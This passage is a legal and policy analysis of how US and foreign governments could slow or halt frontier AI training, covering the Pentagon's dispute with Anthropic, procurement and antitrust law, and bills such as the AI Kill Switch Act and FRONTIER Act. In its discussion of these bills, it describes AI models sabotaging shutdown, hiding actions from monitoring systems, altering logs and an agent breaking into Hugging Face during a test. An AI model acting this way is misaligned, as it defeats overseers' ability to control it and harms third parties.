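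### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has more settled authority over what it buys. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, after talks failed, the administration designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

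The Pentagon had made its designations under two procurement statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the designation before her, finding that it exceeded the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation.

The other designation was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

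On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority did not require any sign of malice. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the ruling would force any contractor to accept the secretary's terms or risk being labeled a national security threat.

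Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the company's products were "definitely" still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic would not allow weapons development or battlefield management, a broader refusal than the two exceptions it had defended in the negotiations.

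One designation remains in force for now. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that defense contractors may have to identify where they use Claude in government work, report that use and end it. Whether this extends to a contractor's general office work will depend on the contract. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it can still train any model it likes and sell it to everyone else.

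A future administration could instead refuse to buy from developers that skipped safety tests, though this would put pressure only on those that wanted government contracts.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives the president three relevant tools. The first is the priority order, which puts a defense contract ahead of a company's other work. A person who willfully refuses an order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to enforce it.

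This power is for getting things made, so it can restrain a company only by using up its capacity, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme to claim the computing power that other developers would need. The president can also allocate scarce materials and facilities. But to control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A president who really wanted to leave chips idle would have trouble making that finding honestly.

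The Act also lets the president demand information, by subpoena if necessary. Biden relied on this power in 2023 when he required companies to report large training runs. A later president could revive this requirement without asking Congress. Officials would then learn when a company was planning a dangerous run, but they would need some other power to stop it.

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing it. The section that provides for voluntary agreements among companies is permanent.

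### When companies want to slow down together

A developer that is worried about its next model may be willing to delay it only if competitors delay theirs too. Antitrust law makes agreeing to do so risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to hold back better products may be breaking it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled and promised not to make such agreements again.

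Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Encouragement from officials doesn't help much either. Oil companies prosecuted in the 1930s for propping up gasoline prices argued that the government had known about the scheme and approved of it, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval gave them no immunity.

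AI companies can share safety research, agree on ways to test models, or lobby together for a law with little antitrust risk. But if they agree to postpone their next training runs, a customer who could prove that it lost money because of the delay could sue them for three times the loss.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make agreements that might otherwise expose them to antitrust claims. The president, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or to preparedness for it. The companies can then draw up an agreement at meetings that the government supervises. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), must certify that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. An approved agreement can last up to five years before it needs renewal.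 A company later sued for something it did under the agreement can use the agreement as a defense against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic, and the government has long-standing agreements with shipping companies. These agreements were all meant to increase supplies or move them faster. Nobody has tested whether an agreement to build less would qualify, but the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so officials who feared AI-assisted attacks on power grids could argue that it would. The bigger weakness is that signing is voluntary. If four developers agreed to wait and a fifth did not, the fifth would gain a lead, and the other four would probably soon stop waiting.

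Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI already have a weaker agreement with the White House, a voluntary accord on independent audits and internal controls that they signed at the end of September. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because these controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, the controls could affect how a company uses a model internally as well as what it sells.

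The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. Shared auditing standards are unlikely to cause antitrust problems. If the group started discussing when each company would train its next model, the president's approval would give its members no more protection from antitrust law than it gave the oil companies.

### Emergencies, secrets and consumers

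Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury has used this law to stop American firms from providing some cloud services to Russia, so it might also support a ban on offering a dangerous model to foreign customers.

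According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the act is an even weaker legal basis than export controls. Congress has barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials," and a model's answers may fall under that exception. The act is also poorly suited to regulating training, because when an American company trains a model in Texas for its own use, there may be no foreign party to the transaction.

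Invention secrecy orders are narrower still. If a defense agency thinks publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret and can renew the order every year. Several thousand orders are in force. They affect only companies that apply for patents, and AI developers do not have to apply. An order might even benefit a developer, since it would keep the method from competitors while the company continued to use it.

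The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency can demand documents early in an investigation, and it has made companies destroy models. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about face recognition, required the company to delete the algorithms it had built from their pictures.

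Under the same remedy, a frontier developer could in principle lose its best model if it had trained the model on data obtained by deception. But the FTC needs the company's consent, a ruling after a hearing or a court injunction to halt anything. It cannot do so by letter, and a case can take years. The FTC would also find it hard to show that a model had harmed consumers if no consumer had used it.

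### Orders that might reach training

Lutnick's order covered access to two finished models. Within Anthropic, it locked out only foreign employees, while American citizens and permanent residents could legally keep using both models. The order did not prevent the company from training a successor.

Export law comes closest to controlling AI development when it applies to AI companies' foreign employees. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both accept that a model's weights are probably "technology" under export law, and that giving a foreign national access to them is probably a "release". The Commerce Department could therefore try to require a license for every foreign researcher who handles a frontier model's weights. It withdrew its only category for model weights in 2025, but Mayer Brown's lawyers point to a holding category that it could use for new technologies.

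Such a rule would have a stronger legal basis than the Fable order. It could badly disrupt a laboratory that relied on foreign staff, but it could not stop the laboratory from continuing with its American staff. Rozenshtein also warns that the rule might shut out some of the people needed to fix the safety problem and would eventually drive away the foreign talent that American AI depends on.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced new limits on selling AI chips to third-party data centers abroad, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Such export controls can make it harder to escape a domestic halt by renting machines in another country, but they don't affect chips already running in the United States.

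The clearest recent delay to a training run was voluntary. On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve its security and safety work, according to *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, on the Ukrainian news site Fraza. He called this a substantial concession, with American rivals only a few months apart. He also proposed that every company wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic could delay its own training without antitrust risk because it acted alone, but it could also reverse the delay without anyone else's agreement.

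A president who wanted a short pause in training could probably get one from some companies by asking, as officials did with GPT-5.6. A company that refused would be in a stronger position than Anthropic was in June, when officials could argue that Fable's foreign users were receiving an export. An American company that trains a model with American staff on American machines exports nothing, and the government has no other power that clearly applies.

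## What a law to slow AI companies would need to contain

Suppose Congress decided to slow frontier AI and one developer wanted to keep training. The company's lawyers would look for work that the law didn't cover, and its managers would weigh the fine against the cost of obeying. An effective law would have to close each route by which the company could carry on. That takes seven things:

1. A definition of the covered activity that includes training and internal use as well as sale, and that officials can apply before a training run is over. Otherwise the company can keep working legally in private.
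2. Knowledge of who is training what, and where. Officials cannot stop a run they have never heard of.
3. Advance approval, or a power to stop a run that has begun.
4. Penalties larger than the gain from defiance. For a company close to a breakthrough, that gain could be enormous.
5. Reach over subsidiaries and over work that the company moves abroad.
6. A competent authority, with staff who can judge test results and no stake in the outcome.
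7. Rules for ending the restraint, so that the company knows what it must do to resume and officials cannot keep an order going for unrelated reasons.

Under a licensing system, a company needs approval before it can proceed, so it must wait when officials are slow or unsure. Allied-General waited in this way at Barnwell while regulators studied plutonium. If officials only have the power to stop training, it continues until they have enough evidence to act.

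No American law has all seven, but three bills from 2026 have some of them. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the same day. In September, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed a much stricter law. (Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.)

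| Requirement | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered activity | Running a model; training not named | Development, internal use and release | Development and release |
| Knowledge | Incident reports | Registration, audits and incident reports | Full access to systems, staff and facilities |
| Approval or power to stop | Orders after an incident | Orders on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | An immediate pause, then approval before release |
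| Heaviest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and prosecution if willful | Dissolution of the company; 20 years in prison |
| Subsidiaries and work abroad | Affiliates count only toward revenue | Affiliates count toward a developer's size | US policy to seek bans abroad |
| Authority | Homeland Security | Commerce | A new department |
| Ending | No end date or conditions | 45 or 90 days, with conditions for lifting | Pause ends once the regulator is running and has set rules |

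### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill would apply to companies that operate an AI system, offer it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must also have been developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users or shut it down.

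Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. These incidents would include a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million in economic damage would also count. After determining that an incident had occurred, the homeland security secretary could order the company to take proportionate action. The company would carry out the order, and officials would verify it through audits or inspections. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no switch of its own.

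The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if he did not answer within five days. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The fines would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If an order shut down the models behind most of that revenue, the company could lose more by obeying than by paying the maximum fine, even after subtracting the cost of running the models. The secretary could also have the attorney general sue. Executives who then defied a judge would risk jail for contempt, which would probably deter them more than the fine.

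### A model used only inside its company

Lieu and Moran's bill is mainly about products. To see how far it covers internal use, suppose a developer spends $300 million on computing to train a new model that only its own engineers may use. The developer also sells an older model, which cost $150 million to train and earned $2 billion last year.

The new model is a "covered technology" because it cost more than $100 million. The developer is a "covered entity" because it sells the older model, which earned more than $500 million. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity," which seems to include the new model. The developer could reply that the bill's tests all concern "such technology," so it is a covered entity only with respect to the model it sells. The article "a" favors the broader reading, but a court might disagree.

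The bill clearly does not apply to a developer with no older product, however capable its new model is, because the developer offers nothing to outsiders and earned nothing last year. A company could also try to get the same result by moving its research into a separate subsidiary. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million, but the bill would still not apply to the subsidiary unless it offered the model to a third party. Homeland Security would have to update both definitions every year and could perhaps close this gap.

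Suppose the new model, while helping an engineer with ordinary coding, alters a log to hide what it has done. This is a covered incident because the model, outside any test, concealed an action from a monitoring system. The secretary could order the developer to stop running the model, which would end its internal use.

It is less certain whether he could stop its training. None of the actions listed in the bill mentions training, but the secretary's order "may include" those actions and so might include others. He could also use the power to stop inference, which means running a model to get output, to block the later stages of training. In those stages, models produce many attempts at a task so that the software can reward the good ones. But a ban on running one model would not stop the company from training a different one from scratch.

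If the engineers had instead found in a planned test that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the secretary could not order anything, because no incident would have occurred. The bill's main weakness as a means of restraint is that officials could act only after something had gone wrong outside a test.

The same exception might excuse an incident like the one that preceded the bill. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Officials could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming once the model broke into another company, because the bill defines red-teaming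 as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so a developer could still claim that exception.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would cover the internal model more clearly. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use. The secretary would first have to find in writing that the model posed a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk would have to come from the model giving weapons help that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Officials could use test results to support the finding, without waiting for an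 accident.

Officials would also know more about AI developers. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would have to register, publish a safety plan, undergo annual audits and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their AI. The largest of these developers would also need a second, government-licensed reviewer with access to unredacted records at any time. If that reviewer found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.

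The bill's definitions may leave a gap early in a training run. A "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company planning a run five times that size could argue that no frontier model existed until a fifth of the run was complete. But the bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training such a model, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover unfinished models.

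The Commerce Department could raise the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold by regulation but could not lower it. As training methods improve, the bill would miss more models that are as capable as those it covers now. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million test has a similar problem because the same money buys more computation as chips improve, but Homeland Security could revise that figure.

A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. These rules would have spared Anthropic much of the uncertainty it faced in June, when Lutnick gave no reason for his letter. They would also make the law poorly suited to a long, general slowdown, because officials would have to keep showing that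 particular models were close to causing a disaster.

Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. A future commerce secretary could not use an export-control letter for that purpose, but might try to justify one on other national security grounds.

### Licensing and the superintelligence ban

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate that a federal agency license the most capable models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a framework that September. Sanders and Casar's bill would go further by pausing advanced AI development until a new department was running and had written its rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and approval before releasing a model, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The charter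 would license the company itself, much as Ball wants rules to apply to developers instead of individual models.

The permanent ban is harder to apply than the pause. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that exceeds human ability. A model that only equaled people would be illegal only under the summary's wording. Under either wording, a company might not know it had broken the law until it had trained the model. The bill would also ban AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a capability that is even harder to test for safely.

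No developer would profit from breaking this law if officials enforced it. A company could lose its charter and have to hand its technology to the government for destruction. MeriTalk explains that this "corporate death penalty" would force the company to dissolve. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. But dissolution may be hard to use against a company whose models thousands of businesses depend on. Companies would know that officials would probably want a penalty between a warning and dissolution.

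Licensing also does harm if officials are too cautious. The long ban on strep A vaccine trials, which Grace describes, shows that a regulator can block useful work for decades with few consequences for itself. Large developers could survive a delay more easily than a small competitor, so a licensing system might leave even fewer firms. Those firms would be easier to supervise but might also have more power to resist.

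### State laws

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, and send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

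Neither law lets officials halt a training run. New York legislators originally passed a ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The two state laws therefore provide some of the information a government would need, but not the power to act on it. Trahan's office treats an Illinois law as closely related to these two.

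California could in principle add that power, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. But a company could still train in a data center outside the state, so a state order would be easier to escape than a federal one.

The federal government has also discouraged states from regulating AI. In February the White House called a Utah bill to require safety plans and incident reports "unfixable," and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, opposes a June proposal by House members to freeze state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said on a panel. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that companies need a consistent national standard (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on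 AI Regulation*, 2026).

### Market access in Europe and control in China

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding 10<sup>25</sup> operations or learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the company to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

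A company that refused could be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3 percent is about eleven days' revenue. An American company could also leave the European market and continue training at home. The Act largely exempts models that a company uses only internally, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Commission therefore has strong power over sales but much less over training.

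China's written rules have a similar limit. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt developers that do not offer services to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and test a model privately without doing either.

Beijing has other ways to control private companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. The following July, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, they ordered app stores to remove its app. Neither company had much hope of overturning the decision against it in court. If China's leaders wanted to halt training at Alibaba or DeepSeek, they could probably do so without a new statute, though secret Bitcoin mining suggests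 they would have more trouble with small, scattered groups. China's leaders need clear rules less than an American president does because companies have so little power to challenge them.

### Data centers and electricity

Governments could also slow AI by refusing permission for the buildings and power it needs. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. The bill would give companies that wanted to build a reason to support a safety law. Texas paused approvals for new projects in August 2026, which shows that a state can withhold approval without a law about AI models.

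A pause in approvals mostly affects future capacity. Existing data centers keep running, and a developer that needs more machines for training can use some that now serve customers. It can also look for sites in another state or generate its own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. A construction ban would also delay data centers for hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with frontier training.

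Cutting the power would be much faster. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in a power emergency. The equipment could stop a training run within minutes, but officials have no authority to use it to stop a model that looks dangerous. Congress could give a regulator that authority as a backup in case a company ignored an order. The regulator would first need to know which data center was running the model.

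### Who should hold the power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, worry that it is dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), lawyers at another firm, Cravath, Swaine & Moore, say there are questions about whether decisions depend on the personalities of a few officials. They note that Amazon reportedly took its concerns about Anthropic's model to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

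Homeland Security would act through its cybersecurity agency, which is better suited to responding to an incident like the one at Hugging Face than to making judgments about biological weapons. The Commerce Department already handles export controls, but it also promotes American business, which gives it a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports.

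A new department would have a clearer purpose, but Sanders and Casar's pause would last until officials had staffed it and written its rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by appointing people who would write weak rules. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms would be harder for a president to influence in these ways, but probably slower in an emergency. Congress could let a single official order a short halt and require a commission to approve a longer one.

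### The bills in December 2026

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Sanders and Casar's bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Sanders's data center bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee.

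Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined AI package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. The original bill would have barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but her outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

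Any bill that does not pass by 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but President Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight and could veto a bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted to override.

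## Compensation, free speech and the limits courts would set

When Nixon closed the biological weapons program, the Army could not sue him for the value of its laboratories or claim a right to keep working. An American AI company ordered to stop work could do both, and could also argue that the official who gave the order lacked authority. A judge can cancel the order if officials lacked authority or violated the company's rights. If the order was lawful but took the company's property, it stands and the government must compensate the company.

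### Whether the president has the authority

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, a few hours before a strike was due to begin. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure (Black, 1952). The defense secretary had sworn that a stoppage would seriously curtail the production of essential weapons and munitions. But Justice Black wrote that keeping production going in a labor dispute was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers," who could authorize a seizure.

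Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the same case. Jackson thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject, and described three situations.

| What Congress has done | The president's power, according to Jackson | An AI order of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its greatest | A halt under the FRONTIER Act, if it became law |
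| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" | A proclamation today stopping all large training runs |
| Ruled it out, expressly or by implication | At its weakest | A halt under another power, after Congress had made the FRONTIER Act the only route |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest group because Congress had already provided other ways to obtain goods and settle strikes. In 1947, Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures.

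A president who ordered a halt to domestic AI training today would probably argue that Congress had left the matter open. That argument is weak because Black's majority opinion in *Youngstown* (1952) has no middle category for cases where Congress is silent. A company could also point to the detailed laws on exports, defense orders and consumer protection and argue that Congress had chosen its methods. Bills that lapse without a vote, though, are weaker evidence of what Congress wants than the seizure amendment it rejected in 1947. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, and a halt to frontier AI would surely raise such a question.

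Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited statutes in his June letter to Anthropic, so the government would have claimed the strongest position. But if using a model is not an export, as the Harvard Law Review essay suggests, those statutes did not authorize the order. Anthropic would normally have to argue this as a statutory claim. In its case against the Pentagon, the company lost its separate claim that the government had violated the separation of powers (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista 2026, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*), but it still won, partly because the Pentagon had exceeded the procurement law.

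Congress can remove most of this uncertainty before an emergency. Jackson noted that in 1939 the attorney general had listed 99 statutes giving the executive branch powers to use in a war or emergency. A law allowing officials to stop dangerous training runs could likewise remain unused until it was needed.

### Taking a business and stopping one

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The government almost always has to pay if it takes possession of a business, but usually doesn't if it only restricts what the owner may do.

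The closest wartime precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942, officials ordered gold mines they considered nonessential to stop work within 60 days. The country was short of copper and skilled copper miners, and officials hoped the gold miners would move to copper mines. They exempted small mines and let owners maintain their shafts and keep their machinery. The order lasted until June 1945. A lower court decided that six companies deserved compensation, and the government put its possible liability at $30 million to $60 million.

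The Supreme Court rejected the claims. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the government had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines, and that the owners' losses were incidental to reasonable wartime regulation. Seven years earlier, in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.*, the Court had made the government pay for losses at a coal mine it had seized to prevent a strike. The company's own managers had kept running that mine, but the government had formally taken possession of it, which largely explains the different outcome.

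*Central Eureka* is encouraging for a government that wants to slow AI. Officials closed lawful gold mines for more than two and a half years because they wanted the workers and equipment elsewhere, and the government owed the owners no compensation, even though nobody thought gold mining was dangerous. A government today could give a stronger reason for stopping a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

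But Burton relied on the fact that the country was at war. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought the order had the same practical consequences as temporary possession. An AI developer's loss might also last longer than the mine owners' did, because its lead could disappear during a halt of a few months, while the gold was still in the ground in 1945.

In peacetime, courts would mainly apply *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking. Judges in such cases weigh three things:

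- **The economic impact on the owner.** The Court considered the whole property, including the station, which still earned money. Anthropic could likewise keep selling its existing models if the government stopped only new training.
- **The owner's reasonable expectations when it invested.** AI developers are in a better position here than the owners of the Barnwell plant, who knew they needed a license. But companies that have publicly warned of catastrophe, and sometimes asked for regulation, would have trouble claiming that a safety rule surprised them.
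- **The character of the government's action.** A general safety rule is easier to defend than a physical invasion of property or a burden placed on one company.

Owners often get no compensation even when a regulation causes them large losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court let Los Angeles ban brickmaking in a residential area without paying a brickmaker whose land fell in value from about $800,000 to $60,000.

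By contrast, the Supreme Court held in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that a state must normally pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before South Carolina banned building on them, and the state courts treated the land as worthless.

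An AI company probably could not rely on this rule, because it could still sell its chips or use them to answer customers' questions. Justice Antonin Scalia also wrote in *Lucas* that owners of personal property, meaning property other than land, should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. Model weights and chips are personal property. A small company whose only asset was a half-trained model would have a more sympathetic claim, but it might still lose because the model is personal property.

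A temporary ban also does not count as a total loss just because it stops everything while it lasts. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month halt to construction around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking and left landowners to argue their cases under the *Penn Central* factors.

Officials would face a larger risk if they demanded the technology itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it made growers hand over, even though raisins are personal property too. Trade secrets can also be property. Under a 1984 ruling on Monsanto's pesticide data, a regulator that promised to keep a company's training methods confidential and then published them might owe compensation.

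### An illustration with Anthropic's value

As an illustration, if the government took over all of Anthropic, it would owe roughly $1.3 trillion, based on The Paypers' figure for the company's market value. The Straits Times' headline gives a higher figure of $2 trillion.

Suppose the government instead banned new training runs for six months but let Anthropic keep selling its existing models. Assume that half the company's value, or $650 billion, depends on future models, and that the ban delays all the profits from them by six months. If investors expect a return of 10 percent a year, the delay costs about 5 percent of $650 billion, or $32.5 billion.

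That sum is only 2.5 percent of the company's value. The brickmaker in Los Angeles lost more than 90 percent and received nothing, so the government would most likely owe nothing here. If Anthropic had a one in ten chance of winning the full $32.5 billion, the government's expected liability would be $3.25 billion, or 0.25 percent of the purchase price.

The result depends on what competitors do. If foreign developers overtook Anthropic during the ban and it permanently lost 40 percent of its value, the damage would be $520 billion. A judge might then be more sympathetic to the company, and if it had a one in four chance of recovering the full amount, the expected liability would rise to $130 billion. Even on these assumptions, restricting the company would cost a tenth as much as buying it.

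### Whether a model is speech

AI companies could also claim that a halt violates their First Amendment right to free speech. Judges have considered similar claims about computer code since the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software.

In 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states held that a professor's encryption source code, the human-readable version of a program, was expressive because cryptographers used such code to explain and test their ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court went further and held that source code in general is protected. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

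Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected that comparison. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to anyone without a gunmaker's license. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote for her court that some code is speech, but not purely functional code. Judges have to ask what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and what the code is for. She borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's argument that nobody has a free speech right to rob a bank, even though robbing one is an excellent way to teach someone how to do it.

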